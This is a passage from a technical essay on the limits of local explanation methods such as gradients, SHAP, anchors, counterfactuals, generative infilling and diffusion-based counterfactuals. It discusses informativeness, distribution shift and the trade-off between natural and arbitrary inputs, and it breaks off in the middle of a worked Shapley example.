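$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} \mid \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}.$$

If the second set is smaller than the first, Günther and colleagues call the explanation non-trivial. That is a low bar, because ruling out one odd function is enough. They call it informative only if it lowers the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels:

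$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1 g(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n g(x_n)}{n}\right].$$

To compute it, we draw $n$ inputs from the data distribution and toss a coin for each to get a label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. We score each function in the set by the mean product of its outputs and the labels, take the highest score, and average this over many repetitions. If outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, a set with just one function has complexity 0, because its expected score on random labels is 0, and a set that can reproduce any labels has complexity 1. With $n = 2$, the set of the two constant functions $+1$ and $-1$ has complexity $1/2$, because one of them scores 1 when the coins agree and both score 0 when they differ.

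An explanation is therefore informative if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$. In that case it restricts what the model can do on inputs other than $x_0$.

For linear functions, the gradient is as informative as an explanation can be, because the gradient and one output determine the whole function. For decision trees, the gradient is non-trivial but not informative. A tree's output is constant except at its boundaries, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere, and learning that it is zero at $x_0$ rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly there.

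Gradients also fail for smooth functions that can change arbitrarily fast. The function $x + 0.001 \sin(10{,}000x)$ stays within 0.001 of a straight line of slope 1, yet its slope at zero is 11. The proof for differentiable functions uses this freedom. It starts with a function that fits the random labels well and bends it in a tiny neighbourhood of $x_0$ until it has the required gradient there. The function's outputs at the labelled points stay the same, so it fits them as well as before.

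SHAP does no better, even though marginal removal runs the model on inputs far from $x_0$. With $d$ features, the SHAP values impose only $d$ equations on $2^d - 1$ unknown averages. They depend on the model's mean output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A decision tree of unlimited depth can enclose each labelled point in a box too small to contain any such point, and use the rest of the space to produce whatever SHAP values are required.

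Günther and colleagues prove similar results for two other kinds of explanation, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 50,000 and no missed payments", together with its precision, which is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label as $x_0$. A counterfactual is an input with a different label from $x_0$, ideally the nearest one, though practical algorithms usually return one that is only close.

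| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; polynomials of any degree | linear functions; functions whose gradients are bounded and change slowly |
| SHAP with marginal removal | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision below 1 | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision 1 | | trees of any depth |
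| Some counterfactual | trees of any depth; continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | | trees of any depth; continuous functions |

*What Günther and colleagues prove about each kind of explanation. Some of the positive results require a large enough $n$.*

Perfect anchors and nearest counterfactuals are informative even for very flexible functions because they guarantee the label across a whole region. A perfect anchor fixes the label throughout its box, and every input closer to $x_0$ than the nearest counterfactual has the same label as $x_0$.

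A similar guarantee can rescue the gradient. Suppose the developer can assure us that, for all $x$ and $y$ within distance $r$ of $x_0$,

$$\lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y) \rVert \le \delta \lVert x - y \rVert.$$

Günther and colleagues call such an explanation locally stable. They show that it is informative for differentiable functions with bounded gradients, whereas the gradient alone is not. If an explanation is locally stable, standard calculus implies that the linear approximation at $x_0$ is wrong by at most $\delta s^2 / 2$ at any distance $s$ up to $r$. With $\delta = 0.2$ and $s = 0.5$, the error is at most 0.025, so the gradient now gives a prediction with an error margin. But the condition must hold at every point of the neighbourhood, which no number of spot checks can establish.

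### When the data lie on a line

Whether SHAP values are informative also depends on where the data are. For models that give one constant output per cell of a square divided into a $k \times k$ grid, SHAP values are informative if the data can fall anywhere in the square and there are enough sample points. Günther and colleagues also put all the data on the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$ and assume that the model's average output is known to be zero, which makes the SHAP values uninformative.

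A $2 \times 2$ grid is enough to see why. Let the model output $1$ when both features are high and $-1$ when both are low, with half of the data in each cell. No real input ever reaches the other two cells. Call the output there $c$ when only $x_2$ is high and $d$ when only $x_1$ is high. For an input with both features high, the formula for the Shapley value gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}(d - c), \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4}(d - c).$$

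With $d = 1$ and $c = -1$, all the credit goes to $x_1$. If we swap the two values, it all goes to $x_2$. Both models give the same output for every real input, so the SHAP values can't help anyone predict the model's output for the next real input. The assumption about the average matters because SHAP values add up to $f(x_0)$ minus the average output and would otherwise reveal that average.

The values did reveal which feature the model uses. But the Rademacher complexity averages over inputs from the data distribution, so knowledge about any other input doesn't count under this definition. The result therefore can't show whether explanations should cover impossible inputs, because the definition already excludes those inputs.

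The framework is also coarse. It classes an explanation as either informative or not, and even a minute drop in complexity counts as informative. Günther and colleagues list measuring the amount of information as future work. They also mention accurate image classifiers with low curvature, whose gradients change slowly, so a trained network need not be treated as an arbitrary differentiable function. Still, the negative results establish that a gradient or a set of SHAP values isn't enough by itself. The user also needs some assurance about how simple the model is or how stable the explanation is. Günther and colleagues find it "hard to imagine" that current local methods are suitable for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses of AI without such assurance.

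### Stating where an explanation holds

One might object that this standard is too strict for a local explanation. An applicant who wants to know why a lender refused her isn't trying to reconstruct the lender's model. If the explanation is right about her file, it arguably doesn't need to be right about anyone else's.

Günther and colleagues reply that every local method used in practice probes the model at points other than $x_0$, so the model's behaviour at those points already affects the explanation. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* supports this with an analysis of eight popular methods, including LIME, occlusion and Integrated Gradients. All eight approximate the model near the input with a simpler function, and they differ only in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error. Each approximation therefore implicitly predicts how the model behaves across its neighbourhood.

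I think the objection is right about one thing, though: a local explanation doesn't have to hold everywhere.

An explanation may cover a very small neighbourhood, as long as the user knows which one. If the applicant learns that her debts counted against her, she will want to know whether paying off half of them would help. The explanation can answer that only if it still applies to her file with the smaller debt. An anchor such as "The model refuses 97% of applicants with debts over 20,000 and less than two years in their job" specifies which files it covers. The claim may be false, but it can be checked against those files. A heat map over a photograph doesn't show which other images it applies to.

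Users can also compare explanations with one another. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor, or a group of users, who don't trust a model's provider. They pool the decisions and explanations they have received and check them for consistency. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on how many queries this takes.

### People as predictors

People can also take the prediction test. In its basic form, participants see a model's decisions on some inputs, along with explanations, and then predict its output on new inputs without explanations. A comparison group sees the same decisions but no explanations. The difference in accuracy between the groups measures how much participants learned from the explanations. The comparison group is necessary because anyone who can recognise a dog can usually predict the output of an accurate dog classifier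 without help.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on vision models, reports that attribution maps were enough for users to spot biases in simpler cases but were of little use for understanding models in complex ones. Fel considers two possible reasons. The models may not reason as people do, or the maps may reveal too little, since they show which parts of an image influence a model's output but not what the model detects there.

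The second reason would explain why simple and complex cases differ. If a map covers the spoon instead of the chocolate sauce, a reader can guess what the network might do with other pictures of spoons. But a map that covers a bird's head doesn't show whether the colour, the beak or the texture of the feathers mattered, so it is little help in predicting what the network will do with another bird.

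When people do poorly with an explanation, their results don't show whether the explanation lacked the information or they failed to extract it. Günther and colleagues address only the first possibility. They regard informativeness as necessary, since no presentation can supply information that the explanation lacks, but not as sufficient.

### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar data

Lee and colleagues' translator was hypothetical, but Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built real models with the same ambiguity. They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that every closing bracket closes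 one that is already open. The training data contained only strings that satisfy both rules, like `(())`, or neither, like `(()(`. Li and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 strings like `())(`, which satisfy only the counting rule.

All of the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but their answers on unfamiliar ones differed widely. Sixty-six followed the counting rule every time, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18, all with a single layer, based their answer on the first bracket alone, answering "true" if it was an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the false ones. Their response to the unfamiliar strings is therefore an artifact that their accuracy on familiar strings did not reveal.

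Li and colleagues wanted to predict which rule a model followed by examining the model only on familiar strings. They looked at its attention heads, the components that determine how strongly the network draws on each position in the string. In some models, a head's attention distinguished the positions where the string up to that point had more closing brackets than opening ones. Any such position proves that a string is badly nested, so they expected these models to follow the nesting rule.

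They were mostly right. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head applied the nesting rule to more than half of the unfamiliar strings, though only 68% of the models that applied the rule had such a head. The relationship held for two-layer and three-layer models separately, and attention patterns improved on predictions from the training settings alone. These checks matter because the 96% would mean little if nearly all deeper models followed the nesting rule anyway, and two-layer models did lean that way. In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn English statements into questions. Of the models with a comparable head, 76% generalised by sentence structure, and 85% of the models that generalised this way had the head.

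Li and colleagues also tried ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what changes. They forced every head in the bracket models to spread its attention evenly. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by 0.6% on average, while behaviour on unfamiliar strings changed substantially. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24, which may be low partly because accuracy on familiar strings hardly changed, leaving little variation to correlate. Even so, someone who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns scarcely mattered.

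The ablations also showed that a head can be a reliable sign of a rule without helping to carry it out. Some of the heads that signalled the nesting rule worked against it. In models with one common type of head, evening out the attention made the models follow the rule more closely. Li and colleagues accept this, and compare their approach to genetic studies that link red hair with tolerance to painkillers. Success on new inputs is the right test of a claim about what a model will do, but it is not enough to support a claim about how the model does it.

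The approach also relied on many models whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings was known. Someone with a single deployed model has no such set of models for checking whether a pattern means what it seems to.

### How a small shift exposes an error

Even an explanation that predicts well on natural inputs can fail after a modest change in which inputs are common. Pan Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a theorem to this effect. Let $f_W$ be the model and $f_E$ the predictor that one gets by following the explanation. Under the familiar distribution $P$, their average losses differ by at most $\varepsilon_0$. Suppose there is a region $A$ of inputs where the explanation's loss exceeds the model's by at least $\delta$ on average. Now draw inputs from $A$ more often:

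$$\widetilde{P} = (1 - \lambda) P + \lambda P(\cdot \mid A).$$

The distribution has changed by at most $\lambda$ in total variation (the largest change in the probability of any event), but the explanation's excess loss is now at least $\lambda\delta - \varepsilon_0$. This holds because the excess is at least $-\varepsilon_0$ on inputs drawn from $P$ and at least $\delta$ on inputs drawn from $A$, and the excess on the mixture is a weighted average of the two.

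Li measures both losses against the true label. To judge an explanation of a model, we can replace the label with the model's own output. The model's loss is then always zero, and the explanation's loss is how often it mispredicts the model. Suppose the explanation is wrong for 1% of natural inputs overall but for half of those in $A$. Then $A$ can contain at most 2% of natural inputs, and a test on a few dozen random examples could easily include none of them. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the share of inputs from $A$ rises to at most 12%, and the explanation's error rate rises from 1% to $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 5.9\%$.

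The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that $A$ exists. Li defends this assumption by arguing that any explanation simpler than the model must differ from the model on some inputs. But those inputs could have negligible probability, and then the theorem doesn't apply, because $\widetilde{P}$ only changes the frequency of inputs that $P$ already produces. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover strings like `())(`, which never occurred in training.

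Li's remedy is to combine many explanations that are each close to the truth. This may well reduce the errors, but the combination still simplifies the model, so the theorem applies wherever the combination is systematically wrong. Another option is to restrict the range of inputs the explanation is meant to cover. If that range excludes $A$ and the explanation is accurate throughout the rest, no change in the frequencies of inputs within the range can expose an error, but users have no explanation for the inputs in $A$.

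## The case for keeping changed inputs natural

An explanation that can cover only some inputs should at least cover those the model will receive. A radiologist, for example, wants to know how a classifier handles real scans. Training constrains the classifier mainly on such scans, so its output for a scan with a black square in it is poor evidence of how it handles unaltered ones.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, argue against changing images with blur, noise or flat colour. They regard a classifier's behaviour on off-distribution inputs as ill-defined, so they find any explanation that relies on it unsatisfactory.

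Unnatural changes to an input can greatly distort an explanation. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) describes a photograph that ResNet-50 labelled "freight car" with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the probability to 0.391, while greying out patches of the background and leaving the car in place lowered it to 0.003. Taken at face value, these numbers would mean that the background matters more than the car. When Agarwal and Nguyen filled the same gaps with generated scenery, the probability dropped substantially only if the whole car was gone.

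They also looked at 100,000 pictures that LIME had produced by greying out patches of 200 photographs. The network labelled about 20.5% of them as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or a hen-of-the-wood mushroom. When the patches were filled with generated content instead, the labels were spread almost evenly. LIME fits its linear model to the network's outputs for such pictures, so its scores partly reflect how the network responds to grey patches.

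Off-distribution inputs also make explanations easier to manipulate. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalising any change in its output when only the entry for sex changed. The new network was just as accurate and made the same prediction for over 98.5% of people. The Shapley value for sex, averaged over everyone, fell to zero under marginal removal but stayed about the same under conditional removal, because the other columns contain information about a person's sex. A company could use this trick to pass an audit that relies on marginal removal, but it would have to change the model's predictions in normal use to fool an audit that uses only natural inputs. However, conditional removal can credit features that the model ignores.

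### Filling the gap with generated content

Chang and colleagues call their method FIDO, for "Fill-In the DropOut region". It looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves the prediction when a generative model redraws the rest:

1. Assign each pixel $u$ a probability $\theta_u$ of staying in the picture, initially 0.5.
2. Use these probabilities to draw a batch of random masks $z$, where $z_u = 1$ keeps a pixel and $z_u = 0$ removes it.
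3. For each mask, have the generative model fill the gaps to match the remaining pixels. Call the completed picture $\hat{x}_z$.
4. Run the classifier on the completed pictures and compute the log-odds of the label, $s = \log p - \log(1 - p)$.
5. Adjust the probabilities to lower the objective below, and repeat for 300 batches. The final $\theta$ is the explanation.

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \theta}\bigl[-s(\hat{x}_z) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\bigr]$$

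The published formula penalises removed pixels instead of kept ones. This must be a mistake, because the best solution would then be to keep the whole image.

Chang and colleagues also tried the deletion game and saw more artifacts with it. They suspect the game is too easy to win because raising the probability of any of the 999 other labels is enough, as it is for adversarial examples.

They compared six fills on 50,000 ImageNet images using two scores, and lower is better for both. The localisation error is again the share of images where a box around the highlighted pixels misses the object. To compute the saliency metric, which Dabkowski and Gal introduced, one crops the image to that box, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it. The score is lowest when the box is small and the classifier still labels the crop correctly with high confidence.

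| Fill used in FIDO | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colour | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Contextual Attention network | 57.0% | −0.021 |

*Results from Chang and colleagues. The last two fills come from neural networks trained to complete images.*

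The strongest generator, the Contextual Attention network, came first on one score and last on the other. Chang and colleagues reply, much as Fong and Vedaldi did, that a map of small regions shouldn't be expected to fill a box around the whole object. Neither score directly measures artifacts. Even this generator left some small artifacts outside the objects, so to suppress them Chang and colleagues kept the coarse, smooth masks from the 2017 proposal.

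Agarwal and Nguyen used the same generator but came to the opposite conclusion about the objective. When FIDO preserves a piece of the object, the generator has to invent everything around it, which it wasn't trained to do. On 50 photographs of birds, it produced backgrounds with stray feathers and beaks. A stray beak can keep the score for "bird" high, so the region that FIDO preserves may look sufficient when it isn't. Agarwal and Nguyen therefore prefer deletion, where the generator only has to continue the background across the gap. Both objectives can cause artifacts, since deletion gives the search more ways to exploit the classifier, while preservation requires more than the generator can do.

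Agarwal and Nguyen added the generator to the sliding grey square, to LIME and to a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's method. On 2,000 ImageNet images, the localisation error fell from 41.9% to 38.95% for the square and from 28.05% to 26.55% for LIME. For the third method, the simplification lowered the error from 29.35% to 24.4%, and adding the generator lowered it only to 24.03%. All three methods also scored better on a test that blanks out pixels, highest-scoring first, and measures how fast the probability drops. This result is hard to interpret because images with blanked-out pixels are the kind of input that Agarwal and Nguyen wanted to avoid.

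They also found that the maps generally became more consistent. LIME picks its patches at random, so its maps can change from one run to the next, but they changed less with generated fills. The exceptions were mostly pictures of birds and medium-sized objects, for which grey patches gave steadier maps.

### Estimating conditional Shapley values

Infilling draws one plausible replacement at a time, while conditional Shapley values average over all of them. Frye and colleagues estimate these averages in three ways.

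The simplest way to keep changed inputs natural is to look up matching records. Researchers did this for a survey with ten yes-or-no questions about drug use, which a model used to predict whether someone had taken LSD. They filled in missing answers with those of a random respondent whose other answers matched the known ones. Matches are easy to find because ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible combinations. There may be no matches when the data contain exact incomes or pixel values.

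Another way is to train a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a record into a short code $z$, and its decoder turns a code back into a record. Frye and colleagues add a second encoder that receives only the known features $x_S$ and learns to predict which codes the full record might have. One draws a code from this second encoder and decodes it to get the missing features:

$$\hat{p}(x' \mid x_S) = \int p(x' \mid z)\, r(z \mid x_S)\, dz.$$

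Here $r$ is the second encoder and $p(x' \mid z)$ is the decoder.

It is also possible to skip the filling altogether. One trains a new network $g$ to predict the model's output from records in which a random subset of the features is hidden:

$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x) - g(x_S))^2\bigr].$$

Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of $f(x)$ over all records that share the known features $x_S$, which is the definition of $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$. The model $f$ runs only on complete, real records, so its behaviour on strange inputs cannot affect the result. But $g$ can be wrong too, and one has to train a new $g$ for every model.

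To compare marginal and conditional removal, Frye and colleagues built artificial data for which the correct explanation is known. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. For a normal point, they drew a hidden value of 0 or 1 and made every feature a noisy copy of it, so the features are either all near 0 or all near 1. In the 1% of points that are outliers, the first five features are near the opposite value from the other fifteen. They trained an isolation forest, which detects points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, and it classified every point correctly. Because the mismatch in the first five features makes a point an outlier, they counted an explanation as correct only if those features had the five largest Shapley values.

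Marginal explanations were wrong in about a quarter of cases at minimal noise and in two thirds at a noise level of 0.15. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often across the whole range.

Marginal removal creates outliers of its own. Suppose a point's twenty features are all near 0, and we keep ten of them and copy the other ten from a random record. About half the time, that record's features are near 1, so the new point has ten features near 0 and ten near 1. The detector's outputs for such mixtures looked very different from its outputs for real points, but the outputs for the mixtures still went into the Shapley values.

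The experiment gave conditional removal an advantage, because Frye and colleagues had written the formula for the data themselves and could sample the missing features from the true distribution. With real data, they would have needed one of the approximations above. The right answer also describes why a point is unusual in the data, which may not be how the detector recognised it, although the perfect accuracy suggests that the two agree.

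As a further check on the drug survey, they trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of questions and measured how much accuracy each question added on average. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original model. Conditional values therefore indicate how much information a feature carries about the outcome, at least when the model is good.

### Limiting the perceptual distance of an edit

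The nearest counterfactual for a refused loan might be the same application with an extra £15,000 of income. Searching for the nearest counterfactual to a photograph instead returns an adversarial example, with changes all over the picture that are too faint to see.

Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, attribute this to the depth of the networks. Each layer can multiply a small change, so the right faint pattern can become a huge one by the last layer. They expect a well-trained classifier to respond more smoothly to natural images, because the true labels vary smoothly there. They considered a realistic generator of such images out of reach even for thumbnails of $224 \times 224$ pixels. Instead of modelling natural images, they penalised the multiplication itself:

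$$\min_{x'} \; (M(x') - T)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l} \lVert C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert x' - x \rVert^2.$$

The margin $M$ is the score of the original label minus the highest score of any other label, so it is negative once the label has changed. The target $T$ is $-2$. $C^{(l)}$ is the network's activations in layer $l$, and the sum over layers is the perceptual distance between the original and the edited image. With $\lambda' = 10{,}000$ and $\lambda = 1$, an edit that greatly changes the activations incurs a large penalty even if it hardly alters the pixels. The explanation is a slightly blurred map of where the pixels changed.

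With this penalty, the edits tended to concentrate on the object rather than the background. On 2,000 ImageNet images, the localisation error fell from 46% to 43%, and multiplying the edit by the gradient lowered it to 41%. Elliott and colleagues chose which layers to penalise using the first 1,000 images, so the improvement may be slightly overstated.

The edited photographs still look the same as the originals, so the changes are hardly natural in the everyday sense. The penalty blocks one mechanism behind artifacts, but the formula doesn't require $x'$ to be likely under $p(x)$, and a good localisation score doesn't show that it is. The method also needs the activations of the inner layers, so it can't be used on models that one can only query.

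### Counterfactual images from diffusion models

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can turn pure noise into a realistic picture step by step, have since made convincing edits possible. A counterfactual can now be a photograph of the same person with darker hair. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, state the usual goal as

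$$\min_{\tilde{x}} \; d(x, \tilde{x}) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\tilde{x}) < 0 \;\text{ and }\; \tilde{x} \in \mathcal{M},$$

where $f$ is positive as long as the label is unchanged, $d$ is a distance and $\mathcal{M}$ is the data manifold. In a typical method, one adds noise to the photograph, lets the diffusion model remove it, and follows the classifier's gradient back through the denoising steps. This suppresses the parts of the gradient that lead away from natural images.

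Researchers usually measure validity by the flip rate, the share of attempts in which the classifier changes its label. They measure realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images inside a separate network. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) points out that FID is too lenient here, because a counterfactual shares most of its pixels with the original photograph. A variant called sFID instead compares edited images from one half of a dataset with originals from the other half. *CounterFlow* (2026) compares the edited images with real images of the new class.

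Validity and realism trade off against each other. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) compared several counterfactual methods and found that those with high flip rates tended to make larger and less realistic edits. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) tested an earlier diffusion method on adding a smile to photographs of faces. As the flip rate approached 100%, the sFID rose above 24, and the images showed visible artifacts, including glowing teeth. The newer method in that paper kept its sFID low even at full strength.

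A label flip can also be adversarial, exploiting a quirk of one particular classifier. Bender and colleagues trained a copy of each classifier to imitate its outputs, starting from different random weights, and checked whether the copy's label flipped too. They call the share of flips that also occur in the copy the "non-adversarial rate".

| Task | ACE | DiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 99.0 / 98.0 | 100.0 / 91.0 | 81.0 / 92.6 |
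| Smile, with a copyright tag as a misleading cue | 34.0 / 55.9 | 88.5 / 12.4 | 94.0 / 100.0 |
| Tumour in tissue samples | 56.5 / 29.2 | 93.0 / 44.6 | 53.0 / 100.0 |

*Flip rate / non-adversarial rate in percent, for three diffusion methods on a ResNet-18 classifier, from Bender and colleagues. SCE is their own.*

On the photographs with the copyright tag, DiME flipped the label in 88.5% of attempts, but only 12.4% of those flips, or about 11% of all attempts, carried over to the copy. Bender and colleagues conclude that keeping images natural is not enough, because a classifier can respond erratically to natural images too. SCE therefore searches on a smoothed copy of the classifier.

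The diffusion model in SCE helps. In a test with synthetic squares, removing it lowered the non-adversarial rate from 96.1% to 41.4%. With the smoothing removed instead, SCE flipped only 2% of the labels.

The comparison somewhat favours SCE, because both the search and the test rely on copies trained to imitate the classifier. When a flip doesn't carry over, the non-adversarial rate also can't show whether the edited photograph is really natural or only looks natural. The odd response is an artifact if the photograph only looks natural, but otherwise it is part of how the original classifier behaves in normal use, and the user may want to know about it.

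*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with a single edit. A large pretrained vision network turns the photograph into a list of numbers, and a learned dictionary splits this list into components such as "rail tracks". The method moves one component to the highest or lowest value found in a validation set, and a diffusion model draws the result. A flip counts as verified only if the real classifier changes its label for the new picture and encoding that picture again shows that the intended component moved.

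In a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, the method found 40 verified flips for a component that corresponds to a view along railway tracks. Retraining the classifier on these counterfactuals raised its accuracy, averaged over pictures with and without such tracks, from 96.4% to 97.2%. On the synthetic squares, the new method produced about 48 counterfactuals per second, compared with 0.02 for SCE, but retraining on them removed only 77.0% of the classifier's errors, compared with 90.6% for SCE's. These repairs are better evidence than realism scores, because retraining on counterfactuals that only exploited a quirk would be unlikely to improve the classifier.

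### Showing only real examples

The surest way to avoid unnatural changes is to explain a decision with unaltered records. One picks real records that are typical of each class and shows the user those closest to the case in question. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, argue for using such prototypes with tabular data. Because prototypes are real records, they avoid combinations that don't occur in the data, such as the ten-year-old with a PhD that a counterfactual search may propose. Karolczak and Stefanowski also argue that people naturally judge a case by its resemblance to typical ones, and find this easier than weighing dozens of scores. Bender and colleagues (2026) cite supporting user studies, in which attribution maps helped people judge a model's decisions no better than the nearest training examples did.

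However, a similar case doesn't show which similarity mattered. If two rejected applicants have the same debts, postcode and age, the model may have used any of these. A record with 500 columns is also hard to read. Karolczak and Stefanowski therefore prefer prototypical parts, small groups of features that often occur together in a class, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet extracted such parts from tabular data.

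They also claim that prototypes confirm that a model interpolates between known examples. This doesn't follow for a model that wasn't built around prototypes. An applicant's file may be very close to a prototype by the chosen distance measure while the model bases its output on the one column where they differ.

### How close one can get to the natural distribution

All of these methods except showing real examples rely on a stand-in for $p(x)$. Chang and colleagues accept that FIDO can't be better than its generator, and expect it to improve as generators do. Generators have improved greatly since 2018, but more realistic images don't necessarily give better explanations. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that an edited scan may reflect the generator's biases as well as the classifier, and that a highly realistic image can obscure the evidence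 the classifier used. One safeguard is to repeat the analysis with another generator. Agarwal and Nguyen did this and found no significant change overall, but their second generator was a later version of the first and may have shared its faults.

A generator may also restore what the mask removed. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs, filled the holes in four ways and ran a classifier that had correctly labelled 92.3% of the originals. The classifier still gave the correct label for 26.4% of the images filled with blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with generated content and 4.4% with noise. Generated content therefore left less evidence of the bird than blur or grey did. Where the classifier still succeeded, the generator may have drawn something bird-like, or the surroundings may have been enough, such as a pond for a duck. Noise lowered accuracy the most, but a bird-shaped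 patch of noise could do that simply because it looks strange.

A generator is more likely to restore what was removed when the gap is small. If a mask hides only the beak, a good generator will draw a new one, the network's output will hardly change, and the explanation will treat the beak as unimportant. Defenders of conditional removal can reply that this is correct, because a beak that the rest of the bird implies adds no information, but the explanation still doesn't tell an engineer whether the network uses the beak.

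It is also hard to check how well a generator fits. A photograph shows only one of the many things that could have filled a gap, so one can't tell whether the generator produces the others in the right proportions. FID doesn't solve this because it measures the quality of a whole set of images, not of each image in it.

Frye and colleagues found a partial check for Shapley values. They estimated the model's output from the known features alone and measured the mean squared difference between the estimate and the actual output. Even a perfect estimate scores above zero, because the known features don't fully determine the output. For the drug survey, looking up matching records gave the best achievable score, 0.0436. Marginal removal scored 0.0634, the autoencoder 0.0536 and the directly trained network 0.0441. Subtracting 0.0436 from each and taking square roots gives typical errors in the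 estimated probability of about 0.14, 0.10 and 0.02. The directly trained network almost reached the true conditional average, but the autoencoder was not much closer to it than marginal removal was.

On images of handwritten digits, the directly trained network scored 0.0121 and marginal removal scored 0.0448. Nobody knows the best achievable score on these images, so the check can show which of two estimates is better, but not how far the better one is from the truth.

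The last difficulty is that generative fills may leave out inputs that are real but rare. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) argues that these fills over-regularise explanations, and proposes a different statistical fill. This could matter for a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them. If the generator always puts cows on grass, no changed image will show a cow on a beach, and the explanation will not reveal the classifier's mistake. Cows do sometimes stand on beaches, so this failure would matter even to someone who cares only about normal use. Published measurements of how often explanations fail in this way are hard to find.

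The 2026 method by Bender and colleagues partly avoids this problem because its limits are looser. It keeps each component within the range found in real data but doesn't restrict how components are combined, which they describe as "a trust region rather than a manifold guarantee". It can therefore remove the tracks from under a freight car even if nearly all freight cars in the data stand on tracks. It would also allow the ten-year-old with a PhD, since the age and the degree each occur in the data. A stricter limit would have to exclude impossible combinations but keep rare ones, and a finite dataset may contain no example of either.

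## The case for explaining the function on any input

If two features always have the same value in real data, researchers cannot tell from natural inputs alone which one a model uses. Those who want an explanation to identify the features a function uses therefore have to run it on inputs in which the two differ, even though such inputs never occur. Scientists separate two causes in the same way, by varying one and holding the other fixed.

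### Two models that agree on all real data

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half, like the lender's duplicated entry. Compare two models:

$$f_A = x_1, \qquad f_B = x_1 + 3(x_1 - x_2).$$

A and B both return $x_1$ on every real file. They differ on the two files that never occur. For $(1,0)$, A gives 1 and B gives 4. For $(0,1)$, A gives 0 and B gives $-3$.

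We want to explain the output for $(1,1)$, which is 1 in both models. With two features, the Shapley formula becomes

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr],$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{2\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\bigr].$$

Two of the four values are the same for both models and both kinds of removal. When no feature is known, we average over complete real files, so $v(\emptyset) = \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 0.5$. When both are known, $v(\{1,2\}) = f(1,1) = 1$.

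Under marginal removal, the missing feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the known feature is. For model A:

- $v(\{1\}) = \tfrac12 f_A(1,0) + \tfrac12 f_A(1,1) = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1$
- $v(\{2\}) = \tfrac12 f_A(0,1) + \tfrac12 f_A(1,1) = \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 0.5$
- $\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) = 0.5$
- $\phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0$

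For model B:

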